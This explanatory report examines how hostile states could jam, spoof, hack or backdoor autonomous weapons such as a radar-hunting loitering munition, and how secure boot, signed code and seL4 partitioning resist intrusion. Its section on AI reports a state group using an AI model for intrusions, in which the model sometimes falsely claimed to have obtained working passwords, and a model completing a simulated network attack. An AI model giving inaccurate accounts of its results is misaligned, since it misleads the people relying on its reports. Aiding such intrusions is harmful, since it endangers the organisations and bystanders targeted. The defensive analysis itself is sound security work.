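# Defending autonomous weapons against state cyberattack, and the risk of unintended use

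## What is an autonomous weapon, and what counts as unintended use?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor, oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote American policy on these weapons. He said in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have fielded them since the early 1980s, often as fairly simple rule-following machines that shoot down incoming missiles. Newer designs can fly to an area and look for targets there with an image-recognition model.

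All autonomous weapons depend on software, and most depend on data that reaches them from outside through sensors and radios. A hostile state that tampers with either can stop a weapon from working or, in the worst case, turn it on people its owner never meant to harm. A radio link lets commanders call the weapon back if this happens, but it also gives an attacker a way in, which is much of the reason these weapons are hard to defend.

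### Who selects the target

Definitions usually start from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ..." ("engage" here means attack). The Israeli Harpy drone, which has hunted enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, is a reasonable but disputed example. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) counts it as arguably autonomous under the directive. The Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (2021) places it closer to the borderline, because crews commonly program it with specific objectives before launch.

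Operator-supervised autonomous weapons select their own targets, like other autonomous weapons, but are designed to let an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has failed. The standard example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships. When more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that aims and fires at them.

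A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Horowitz's example is the radar-homing missile. A pilot decides that a particular enemy radar is a legitimate target and launches the missile. Some distance out, the missile turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it.

The distinction depends on whether a person selected the target, not on whether anyone supervises the weapon. The radar-homing missile is semi-autonomous because the pilot picked the radar, even though nobody supervises the missile after launch. If the radar turns out to be on the roof of a school, the missile hits it anyway. A sailor may watch the Phalanx the whole time, but it is still autonomous because the sailor did not pick the incoming missile as its target.

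The Department of Defense considers an operator's choice of target precise enough if it is a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not if it is a general class or type, such as a model of tank. This standard can be hard to apply. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the operator's choice still covers each tank that the swarm might find separated from the others.

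The definitions have a second weakness, which matters more for security. They classify a weapon as autonomous based on what it can do, but as semi-autonomous based on what its owner intends. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision on each attack, so it works as a semi-autonomous weapon. If only a software setting requires the operator's approval, an intruder could make the weapon autonomous by changing that setting, and the label "semi-autonomous" doesn't indicate how hard that would be.

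Some other definitions are narrower. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) reports that a UN expert group agreed on a definition in 2026 that largely follows the American wording but covers only systems capable of lethal attacks. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it owned no fully autonomous weapons.

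### An example: the radar-hunting munition

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. In a hypothetical example, the crew assigns one an area and launches it. It spends two hours searching for radar vehicles (lorries that carry an air-defence radar), and when it recognises one, it dives and explodes. Until then, the crew can recall it by radio.

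Real weapons come close to this. The Harpy can stay in the air for up to two and a half hours. Horowitz describes a munition that checks one image after another until its classifier finds a Russian tank, although nobody can recall the munition after launch.

The invented munition is an autonomous weapon under the directive because "radar vehicle" is a type of target and no person selects the individual lorry. Loitering alone would not make it one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* excludes munitions that merely wait for a good moment to strike a target that a person has already designated. The munition also fits the UN group's characterisation, which, as the chair explains in a UN transcript, still covers a system when people set the class of target and the system determines which objects in that class to attack.

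Whether the munition is also operator-supervised is harder to settle. The recall radio lets the crew intervene, provided that someone is watching and the message gets through. If an enemy jams the radio, the crew can no longer supervise the munition, which can still select and attack targets.

### Unintended engagement, unintended use and failure

The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If a munition sent to destroy a radar vehicle hits a bus instead, that is an unintended engagement. So is a strike on the radar vehicle that kills far more bystanders than the commander was prepared to accept.

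Unintended use is a wider category that includes every unintended engagement, any use ordered by someone without authority, and any use that continues after a recall. Suppose a ceasefire begins an hour into the flight and the crew sends the recall, but the munition still destroys an enemy radar vehicle. It has hit the kind of object its commander sent it to hit, so one could dispute whether the engagement was unintended. But the commander had clearly withdrawn permission, and the consequences for the ceasefire could be worse than those of many targeting errors. The directive draws a roughly similar distinction, as it lists both unintended engagements and interference by unauthorised parties for designers to consider.

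The directive defines "failure" as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended. The causes it lists include human error, malfunctions, coding mistakes, enemy cyberattack, infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming (drowning a radio signal in noise) and spoofing (sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine). Under this definition, a weapon hacked by an enemy has failed in the same sense as one with a broken wire. The definition also covers perceived failures, such as when a crew wrongly believes its munitions are compromised. The crew may then ground them all, which helps the attacker nearly as much as compromising them would.

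The directive defines minimising failure as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never attacking anything. The directive gives no number for "acceptable" and leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to work overseen by a Pentagon under secretary.

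### Safety and security

Safety means that a weapon does no unintended harm through faults or accidents, and security means that an adversary cannot cause it to do such harm. The directive refers designers to separate standards for system safety and cybersecurity, and practitioners in the two disciplines reason about risk differently.

A safety engineer asks how often things go wrong. Suppose the munition will hit a civilian lorry only if three faults coincide on one flight: the recognition model mistakes the lorry for a radar vehicle, the navigation has drifted so that the munition is outside its assigned area, and the crew's recall does not arrive. Give each fault a chance of one in a thousand per flight (the numbers are invented) and let them be independent. The chance of all three together is

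$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-9},$$

or one flight in a billion, which most people would call acceptable.

An attacker does not wait for coincidences. A state that can forge navigation signals, jam the recall and find out what kind of lorry fools the model can bring about all three conditions on the same afternoon, over a place it has chosen. If *a* is the chance that such an attacker goes after a given flight and *s* the chance that the attack works, then the total risk is roughly

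$$P(\text{harm}) \approx a s + (1-a) \times 10^{-9}.$$

With *a* at one in a hundred and *s* at one in ten, the first term is one in a thousand, a million times larger than the second. Making the parts ten times more reliable would then barely change the total. If the weapon is well defended, *s* might be tiny, and ordinary faults would matter again. No amount of accident-free flying is good evidence about *a* or *s*, because *a* depends on what the adversary wants at the time and *s* depends on what it has learned about the weapon.

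Weapons in a fleet also don't always fail independently. Loose wires in fifty munitions are mostly unrelated faults, but a single software flaw can make many weapons of the same type fail together, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Vignard points out in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, that shared code copies a vulnerability into every weapon that runs it, and that people may take longer to notice the flaw in autonomous weapons because operators are further from them in space and time.

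Vignard draws a comparison with stock-market "flash crashes", in which trading algorithms that each follow their own correct logic interact and send prices plunging before a human can react. She writes that something similar could happen by accident between opposing military systems, and that someone could also trigger it deliberately with a cyber operation.

### The parts of the weapon

A weapon's attack surface is every point where an outsider can feed data or commands into it. For the radar-hunting munition, this includes points outside the munition itself.

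Its sensors are a camera and, on many real weapons of this sort, a receiver that picks up radar emissions. They are designed to take in whatever is in the search area, including anything an enemy puts there. The navigation system typically calculates the munition's position from satellite signals and from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Satellite signals are accurate, but an enemy can interfere with them because they come from outside the munition. Inertial sensors need no outside signal, but their errors build up over a two-hour flight. If the calculated position is wrong, the munition can search the wrong valley even when it correctly applies the boundary of its assigned area.

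The onboard computer steers, keeps time, checks the boundary and runs the target-recognition model, which is software trained on many example images to recognise radar vehicles. The model produces a score rather than a definite identification, and the computer compares that score with a threshold that somebody chose beforehand. An attacker can therefore either show the model something misleading, without altering the software, or break into the computer and change the model, the threshold or the boundary.

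If the score is high enough, the computer signals the firing circuit, the electrical path that arms and detonates the warhead. The circuit is the last point where an explosion can be prevented. In a simple design, it acts on any signal the computer sends, so whoever controls the computer also controls whether the warhead detonates.

The command link is the radio channel that carries orders to the munition and its reports back to the crew. *Defining Autonomy*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the link on most of today's drones as a continuous tether that operators use to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire. Without it, according to the brief, most drones fall out of the sky or drift off course. The radar-hunting munition can do all these things without the link, which is much of the reason for building it, but its crew needs the link to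 recall it. Cutting the link mostly makes an ordinary drone useless, but the munition carries on and its crew can no longer stop it.

The ground station at the other end of the link is the computer the crew uses to enter the search area and target type and to send the recall. An intruder in the ground station doesn't need to forge orders, because orders sent from it go through the proper channel and look genuine. The damage may also extend well beyond one munition. CSIS describes a growing layer of command software that assigns tasks to hundreds or thousands of unmanned platforms at once.

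An attacker may tamper with a weapon years before its crew unpacks it, because its chips, software and the training images for its recognition model pass through many suppliers. The workshops that later repair and update the weapon give an attacker much the same access.

### Cyber operations and electronic warfare

A cyber operation acts on a weapon's code or data, for instance by planting malicious software in the onboard computer. Electronic warfare acts through the radio spectrum, here mainly by jamming and spoofing. Lundgren and Wood observe that jamming and spoofing target a capacity, such as navigation or communication, and often cover a whole area rather than a single platform.

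A jammer has to be within radio range, and the link usually comes back when the jamming stops. Malicious code, by contrast, can enter at the factory, sit undetected in the weapon and, as Vignard warns, act without notice. It stays there until someone finds and removes it.

Electronic warfare and cyber operations overlap wherever a radio signal carries information that a computer will act on. Forging a satellite signal is an electronic warfare technique, but it puts false data into a computer that is otherwise working correctly. A forged order to the munition also travels by radio, and it succeeds only if the munition's software accepts it. Jamming can serve a cyber operation too. When the munition loses its link, it switches to its fallback behaviour (whatever its makers programmed it to do when it can no longer trust its link, navigation or software), and an intruder may have altered that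 part of the program. The crew has little chance of telling these cases apart in the moment, because the ground station gets no reply whether the munition failed to receive the recall order or received it and did not act on it.

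## How can a hostile state attack such a weapon, and what has been shown?

A hostile state can jam an autonomous weapon, feed it false signals, break into its software or tamper with its parts before delivery. Researchers and military testers have shown that several of these attacks work on unarmed drones and on weapons still in development. Much less is publicly known about attacks in the field. The public record includes intercepted video, infected computers and a captured drone, but apparently no confirmed case in which an intruder made a weapon attack something its owner had not meant to target.

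### What a state has that a lone hacker lacks

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, describes the Pentagon's four tiers of cyber attackers. An attacker in the lowest tier has only public information about the target. One in the highest tier combines several sources of intelligence, runs long operations, and may develop detailed technical knowledge of the system. Most of that difference is preparation, which a state can do years before it needs the results. Defence officials told GAO that a determined adversary could spend months or years on American weapon systems. Once inside a system, the adversary can also wait for a good moment to act.

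A state can also recover a munition that has crashed or failed to explode, then study its software and test how it responds to different signals. In a civilian example cited by GAO, researchers who had examined the code and internal wiring of a Jeep Cherokee broke in remotely through an internet-connected component in 2015, shut off the engine and took control of the brakes. An attack developed on one vehicle or munition will often work on every other one that runs the same software.

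Intelligence services can place or recruit people in the supply chain, and Vignard warns that someone there could deliberately put a backdoor (a hidden way in) into the code. GAO uses "insider" for a person with authorised access and "near-sider" for someone without authorisation who can physically reach the system, such as a visitor touring a warship. Few lone hackers can become either. In one test GAO reviewed, the weapon satisfactorily kept out remote users but not insiders or near-siders.

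Signals intelligence, the collection and analysis of an opponent's transmissions, can reveal which frequencies a weapon uses and when its crew communicates with it. Listening posts and radars can also help an attacker track a munition in flight, which matters for spoofing.

Finally, states collect software flaws that nobody has disclosed to the software's makers. Such a flaw is valuable because no repair exists for it, and it can last a long time. Vignard gives the example of Heartbleed, a bug that went undiscovered in many of the world's computer systems for almost two and a half years. A state's collection can also end up with people who could never have built it. Vignard describes how a group called the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue, an attack tool that a government agency had developed, and leaked it online. In 2017 it became part of the WannaCry ransomware.

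Saltini (2024) argues in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* that attacking a military AI system often takes less expertise than designing and training it, so poorer states and armed groups could do it too. That is plausible if the attacker only wants to make a weapon fail. Making it fail in a chosen way, at a chosen time and place, takes much more knowledge of the weapon, and a state's resources matter more for that kind of attack.

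### What an attack can achieve

The table sorts attacks by result, which matters more to people near the weapon than the technique does. It uses the radar-hunting munition as the example.

| Result | Example | Can it cause unintended use? |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling | Malicious software shuts down the munition's computer | Usually not, unless it disables only the recall or a safeguard |
| Misdirecting | False satellite signals lead the munition into the wrong valley | Yes |
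| Taking over | An intruder in the ground station assigns a new search area | Yes |
| Planting a dormant flaw | A supplier's employee hides code that later changes the target type | Yes, once something triggers it |
| Stealing designs or keys | An intruder copies the munition's software, or the secret keys that mark orders as genuine | Not by itself, but it makes other attacks easier |

Security specialists usually sort attacks differently, by what happens to the data, and Saltini does the same. Integrity attacks corrupt data so that a system makes wrong decisions, confidentiality attacks expose secrets, and availability attacks stop a system from working. This convention is useful to whoever runs the computers, but it can put a harmless attack and a dangerous one in the same class. For example, shutting down the munition and jamming its recall are both attacks on availability, but the owner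 loses a weapon in the first case, while jamming leaves an armed munition in the air that nobody can call back.

Misdirection is a bigger problem for an autonomous weapon than for a piloted one. If false signals push a piloted drone off course, the pilot may notice from the video that the landscape is wrong, and the drone will not attack until the pilot fires. The radar-hunting munition will search whatever valley it reaches and select a target itself, so the attacker doesn't have to choose the target or control the munition closely. Since most wrong valleys contain no radar vehicles, the munition will most likely be wasted. The danger is that it reaches a valley containing its owner's radars, or something the recognition model misidentifies as a radar.

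A dormant flaw is hard to assess in advance, since its effect depends on what the attacker wrote. It could ground a fleet on the first day of a war or widen the list of targets. Vignard adds that long flights out of contact give an adversary more time to find and exploit a weakness unnoticed. She also asks whether, if someone found a flaw during flight, the owner could repair it remotely, recall the weapon or shut it down.

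An attacker who steals a copy of the weapon's software can rehearse on its own computers until an attack works, and one who steals the keys can send orders that the weapon will accept. Theft may seem less serious than it is because it does no immediate harm. Attackers have many places to steal from. GAO (2026) reports that roughly 200,000 private companies supply the Pentagon, that many of them store sensitive information on their own computers, and that they face growing threats from adversaries who want it.

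In a war, a state mostly wants the other side's munitions to stop working, and disabling them is easier than turning them on bystanders. Vignard suggests one reason to redirect them anyway, using an imagined scenario in which an attacker makes an autonomous weapon strike civilians or its owner's forces. Besides causing destruction, the attack would make the owner lose confidence in the whole class of weapon, and the owner might ground it until investigators found the cause. An attacker might also want to discredit the owner or start a fight between two other countries.

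### Taking control of a drone with false GPS signals

In June 2012, a University of Texas team showed that someone on the ground could move a drone by transmitting false GPS signals. The team ran the trial at White Sands Missile Range at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012, *Drone Hack*). Their target was the university's own Hornet Mini, an unarmed drone about five feet long and typical of those that police forces used. They tested it as the manufacturer sold it.

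The drone hovered about 60 feet above the ground, using GPS to help hold its position automatically. From a hilltop about 620 metres away, the team sent counterfeit signals, and the drone's receiver immediately locked on to them instead of the real ones. The counterfeit signals then indicated that the drone was moving when it was not, so its autopilot corrected by flying in the opposite direction. In the last three demonstrations, a false reading of upward movement sent the drone sharply down, and a safety pilot stood by to stop it from going out of control.

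The Hornet Mini plunged even though it measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height that GPS gave. Its software still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict what the height should be, and this was enough for the attack to work. Adding a second sensor protects a weapon only if the software doesn't let false data in by another route.

In *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*, the University of Texas at Austin called the trial the first known unequivocal demonstration that such a takeover was feasible. The team later published a journal paper, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014).

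The trial has clear limits as evidence about weapons. The drone used civilian GPS signals, which anyone with the right equipment can imitate. Military signals are encrypted, and Shepard and colleagues say they would be incredibly difficult to spoof. The team's control was also brief and fairly crude. To steer the drone, the operator needed to know its true position to within metres, in real time, and would have had to predict how its autopilot would react. The team concluded that crashing a drone this way is easy but controlling it finely is hard.

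An attacker may not need fine control of an autonomous munition, since a steady error of a few kilometres could put it over the wrong valley. The Texas trial did not test anything like this, and its drone had no targets to choose.

Shepard and colleagues estimated in 2012 that more than 100 university researchers around the world could build a similar device from scratch with a year of dedicated work. They also thought a cheap commercial signal simulator would be enough to confuse a civilian drone. A state could easily build such a device or buy a simulator.

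### What happened when the Pentagon attacked its own weapons

The broadest public evidence about real weapons comes from GAO's 2018 review. GAO's auditors interviewed officials and read reports by the Pentagon's test teams, which had tried to break into major weapon systems between 2012 and 2017. Most of the weapons were in the later stages of development.

Nearly all the major programmes that underwent operational tests in those years had vulnerabilities that could compromise their missions. A two-person test team got into one system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, where it could see their screens and watch how they reacted as it disrupted the system. One team displayed a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Another copied 100 gigabytes of data.

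The methods were mostly simple. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several found working passwords on the internet because nobody had changed the defaults after installing commercial software. Scanning a system to see what is connected, a routine first step in an attack, sometimes caused parts of it to shut down. One test had to stop after a scan because of safety concerns. This is worrying in a weapon because an intruder who is only looking around could cause a fault that nobody intended.

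Operators seldom noticed the teams. This is even more troubling for the question of unintended use, because a crew that cannot tell someone else is in the system has no reason to recall the weapon. One team worked for several weeks without detection, and another went undiscovered despite being deliberately "noisy". When one team briefly disabled a system by restarting it, the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Elsewhere, intrusion detection software did identify the team's activity, but the operators had stopped paying attention to its warning light because it was always red.

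Some of these problems were already known. One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the team used the old ones to take control again. Officials said that they had identified a solution but that it had not been put in place because of a contractor's error.

Several programme officials objected that the tests were unrealistic because the testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. The test organisations and officials from the National Security Agency disagreed, saying that an enemy has more time and money than a test team, which the extra information partly offsets. The objection would be reasonable if the attacker were a lone hacker, but probably not if it were a state that had captured one of the weapons or stolen the design.

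The tests were too gentle in other respects. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. The teams generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. They did not look for counterfeit parts, and they generally did not test specialised components such as industrial control systems, which are computers that run engines and similar equipment. One team could not attack the contractor's network, on which the weapon depended. An advanced state would have tried all of this, so GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably did not know the full extent of its vulnerabilities.

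But the review provides less evidence about unintended engagements than its most alarming examples suggest. GAO doesn't name the weapons, so a reader can't tell whether any of them selected its own targets. "Full control" of a system in a test report may mean control of its computers, and in none of GAO's examples did a team change what a weapon would fire at. The programmes also had a chance to fix the flaws before the weapons entered service. The tests show that a moderately skilled team could get deep into many American weapons and stay there, which is necessary but not sufficient for turning one on the wrong target.

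Later reports suggest partial improvement. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that newer programmes had done or planned more cybersecurity testing during development than older ones. But three of the five programmes whose contracts it examined had awarded them without cybersecurity requirements. In fiscal year 2023, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported that relatively simple cyberattacks delivered by radio had caused critical mission disruptions. This matters especially for drones and munitions, which an enemy can often reach only by radio.

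There may be less evidence of this kind in future. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office lost much of its staff in 2025, and that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

### Attacks in the field

Most confirmed intrusions into military drone systems have involved spying or malware infection. In December 2009, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Iranian-backed militants in Iraq had used cheap commercial software to intercept live video from American Predator drones. The video was unencrypted, so the militants needed only to receive it. American officials acknowledged the problem and said they had no evidence that anyone had taken control of a drone. This falls under theft of information in the table, because intercepting the video could help people on the ground hide but could not redirect a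 missile.

In October 2011, *Wired* reported that malware had infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews fly Predator and Reaper drones remotely. The Air Force confirmed the infection but said that the malware was designed to steal login details, that it was found on a support system separate from the flight controls, and that crews had kept control of their aircraft throughout. *Wired*'s sources said it had reached both classified and unclassified machines. The case shows that malware can infect computers at a base where crews operate armed drones, even when nobody seems to have aimed it there.

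Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011 would be much stronger evidence if Iran's account of it were true. Nobody disputes that Iran had the drone, with only minor damage to its underside. An Iranian engineer said that Iran jammed the drone's communication links, which made it switch to an autopilot that relied on GPS to fly home. He said Iran then sent false GPS signals so that the drone landed in Iran as though it had reached its base in Afghanistan. American officials attributed the loss to a malfunction.

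Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. They also mention a conjecture that the drone's makers had programmed it to fall back on civilian GPS whenever it lost those signals. If so, an attacker could have jammed the military signals and forged the civilian ones. The Texas trial, half a year later, showed that forging civilian signals works, but not that Iran did so. It is reasonable to treat the capture as confirmed but not the method, and even on Iran's account the attack resulted only in the loss of the drone.

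In July 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said it had worked with volunteer hackers to destroy data at Gaskar, a Russian drone manufacturer, and to disrupt its production. The attackers had an interest in exaggerating the effect on production.

The same month, Russian developers reported an attack on the servers that distributed their "1001" firmware, software that adapts Chinese civilian drones for military use. They said the intruders displayed false messages on operators' terminals and disabled the distribution system, but did not tamper with the firmware itself. Here the victims confirmed the intrusion, although they would have had reason to play down its extent. The case is worrying because an intruder who controls such a server could plant a flaw in many drones at once, if the drones accept whatever the server sends.

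There is good evidence from outside weapons systems that a cyber operation can cause physical destruction at a well-guarded site. Vignard cites Stuxnet, malicious software that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility by making them spin out of control. The centrifuges stood in a known place and repeated the same task for months, which gave the attackers time to prepare. A munition that flies for two hours is a harder target, unless the attacker gains access to it before launch.

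None of these cases involved an intruder making a weapon attack an unintended target, and there seems to be no publicly confirmed case elsewhere. Jamming in Ukraine has sent many weapons off course by disrupting their guidance signals, but this does not give the enemy control of them.

It is debatable how reassuring the absence of a demonstrated takeover should be. Until recently, armed forces used few autonomous weapons that combined long flights with radio links and broad target types, so attackers had few opportunities. A state that had planted a flaw would save it for an important moment. If a hacked munition hit a bus, its owner might mistake the attack for a malfunction or keep the cause secret. On the other hand, states have attacked each other's computers for decades, and they seem to have found espionage and sabotage more useful than commandeering weapons. The record supports treating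 a hostile takeover as possible but undemonstrated, and it gives no basis for estimating how often one will happen.

### How AI has changed the attacker's means

Finding an unknown flaw and building a working attack from it used to require scarce experts, which helped keep good attacks in the hands of states. Computer scientists have been trying for years to automate this work. In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, machines had to find and repair flawed code in seconds while looking for weaknesses in their rivals' systems. Vignard reports that the team behind the winning machine, Mayhem, later received a Pentagon contract to search for flaws in the American military's own software. The same tool can help an attacker who finds a flaw before the defender does.

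General-purpose AI models can now carry out much longer attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Human operators still made the main decisions, and the model sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in some of its attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have raised an alarm.

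A simulated company network most resembles the parts of a weapon system that run ordinary commercial software, such as contractors' offices, update servers and many ground stations. GAO notes that many weapons also run such software. AI tools are likely to help an attacker most in the offices, servers and ground stations, where the attacker can steal designs and keys or reach the software before a crew loads it. The munition itself may use unusual hardware with no public documentation, and an attacker may be able to reach it only by radio, for an hour or two, from a particular location. Taking over a company network does not show that an AI model can attack a munition under these conditions. It also does not show that the AI model can make a recognition model choose a particular wrong target, which requires a different kind of attack.

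The danger could also be greater than tests on simulated networks suggest. Some of the weapons in GAO's review were easier to break into than a well-run office network, with default passwords and operators who ignored alarms. A state could also combine AI with advantages that no simulation includes. For example, it could give a model the software from a captured munition and let it search for flaws for months. This might allow a state to study every type of weapon its opponent owns, when previously it had enough experts to study only a few.

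## How can the weapon's hardware and software resist intrusion?

Engineers can make a weapon much harder to break into by checking its parts, letting only approved software start, dividing that software into sealed compartments and restricting access to the ground station. The best public evidence comes from an American programme in which professional attackers who had the source code failed to break out of one compartment of a helicopter's computer. But these defences do little against an intruder who uses an operator's stolen identity or shows the weapon's camera something misleading. A firing gate, a small, separate component that must approve an engagement before the weapon can fire, can limit the harm when the other defences fail.

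### Checking the parts

Before assembling the radar-hunting munition, its maker can trace each part to the factory that produced it, test a sample of chips against known good ones, and compare each software file with the version the supplier says it shipped. These checks catch crude counterfeits and files altered in transit. They are much weaker against a supplier's employee who hides a function in the genuine product, because the file then matches what the supplier shipped, and testing may miss the function if it stays dormant.

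Suppliers also introduce flaws by accident. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) describes a test on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A Red Team (professional attackers hired to test a system) compromised it within an hour through configuration and memory problems involving other companies' components. No maker can inspect every line of code it buys, so it is safer to design the munition as if some part of it were hostile.

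### Secure boot and signed code

The finished munition may spend years in depots and repair workshops, where an intruder could replace its software. Secure boot is a chain of checks that prevents altered software from starting. It uses digital signatures. The maker calculates a signature from a piece of software and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but not produce a new one. When the crew switches the munition on, the checks run in order:

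1. A small program in the processor, which nobody can rewrite, starts first. It holds the maker's public key or a fingerprint of it, and engineers call it the hardware root of trust.
2. This program checks the signature on the boot loader, the software that starts everything else.
3. The boot loader checks the operating system, which then checks the remaining programs.
4. If a signature does not match, the munition refuses to start or loads only a minimal repair program.

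The signatures need to cover data as well as programs, including the recognition model, its threshold and the list of target types.

Secure boot stops someone with brief access to the munition from leaving altered software on it. Signed code also limits what an intruder can do from a distribution server like the one that supplied Russia's "1001" drone firmware, as long as the developers keep the signing key somewhere else. But a signature shows only who approved the software. The munition will accept a supplier's hidden function if it is in the code when the maker signs it, and will accept anything signed with a stolen key. An intruder may also install an old version that the maker signed before discovering a flaw in it, unless the munition keeps a permanent version count and rejects earlier versions.

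### Separating critical software from the rest

An attacker can also exploit a flaw in running software without changing any stored file, and secure boot does not detect this. The damage then depends on what else the compromised program can reach. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how a Red Team got into a conventional quadcopter through a flaw in its video camera. The team then overwrote the encryption keys that protected the radio link and flew the drone back to its own base.

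Separation prevents this by dividing the software into partitions, each with its own memory. The kernel, the core program that controls access to memory and devices, lets partitions communicate only through channels the designers have specified. The munition's video software could then pass images to the recognition model but could not reach the keys, the clock or the boundary of the search area.

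Engineers can add separation to an existing aircraft. This matters because many weapon systems are older than the modern cyber threat from Russia and China, as the general in charge of the US Air Force's cyber defence told Pomerleau (2021) in *Air Force cyber defense taking aim at core weapon systems*. Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* how engineers converted the Little Bird's mission computer, which handles communication and the camera. A second computer flies the aircraft.

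The engineers first ran the old software unchanged inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of a secure kernel. This added no protection by itself, but it let them divide the software among several virtual machines with narrow channels between them. They then rewrote the most critical parts, including communications and cryptography, as small programs that needed no virtual machine. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux, which they expected to contain flaws. Finally, they analysed the security of the whole system.

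In a simplified version of the design, only the cryptography program connects to the flight computer's network, so an order from the radio must pass that program's check before it can affect the flight. An attacker who takes over the camera software can send false data through the permitted channel but cannot send orders to the flight computer.

### How attackers tested the design

The conversion was part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA programme that used formal verification, or mathematical proof that software meets its written specification. The researchers worked first on a small quadcopter, then on the Little Bird. Klein and colleagues report that in 2013, before the work began to take effect, the Red Team could have crashed the Little Bird or sent it anywhere. The quadcopter was even easier to attack, partly because its radio link was unencrypted.

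The researchers gave the Red Team the design documents, analysis results, source code and finished programs for both aircraft. Most attackers have far less, though a state that had stolen the design might have nearly as much. In flight demonstrations, attackers took complete control of the original quadcopter by radio, but the rebuilt one resisted the same attacks and finished its mission.

DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) reports that the Red Team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt Little Bird and did not get in. The researchers then gave the team full control of the partition that ran the camera, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. The team could not get out of that partition or disrupt anything beyond it.

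The researchers repeated the attack in flight in February 2017. Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot on board, while DARPA mentions two test pilots. Cofer and colleagues describe two attacks used in the flight tests. In one, a virus on a device plugged into a maintenance USB socket was meant to spread and disable the camera. In the other, malicious camera software, representing an attack through a supplier, was meant to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Both attacks failed against the final version.

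In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the Red Team found the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack". The team identified no break in the isolation between partitions and no memory corruption in the verified components it assessed. In 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacker conference, where attackers also failed to break into it.

This is strong evidence that separation can contain an intruder, but weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, since neither aircraft chose targets. The Little Bird's camera was a non-critical device that the designers could confine and distrust, whereas the munition uses its camera's images to select what to attack. A sealed partition would stop an intruder in the camera software from redrawing the search area, but the intruder could still send the recognition model a fake image of a radar vehicle.

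### What the proof covers

The secure kernel on both aircraft was seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code. Klein and colleagues describe several computer-checked proofs about it. The central proof shows that the kernel always behaves as specified. Others show that a partition cannot gain more authority than the designers' access policy allows, cannot change data without permission and, in a suitably configured system, cannot obtain another partition's secrets. Unlike tests, the proofs cover every possible input.

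A proof still depends on its assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, and several matter for a weapon:

- The hardware works as specified, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level code for one common type of processor are correct.
- Another 1,200 lines or so, which load the kernel and set it up, have done their job properly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, as some cameras and network cards can, do not overwrite the kernel.

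The proof of secrecy also does not cover timing channels, through which a program can infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The seL4 project notes that some of the proved properties do not hold for every processor and configuration.

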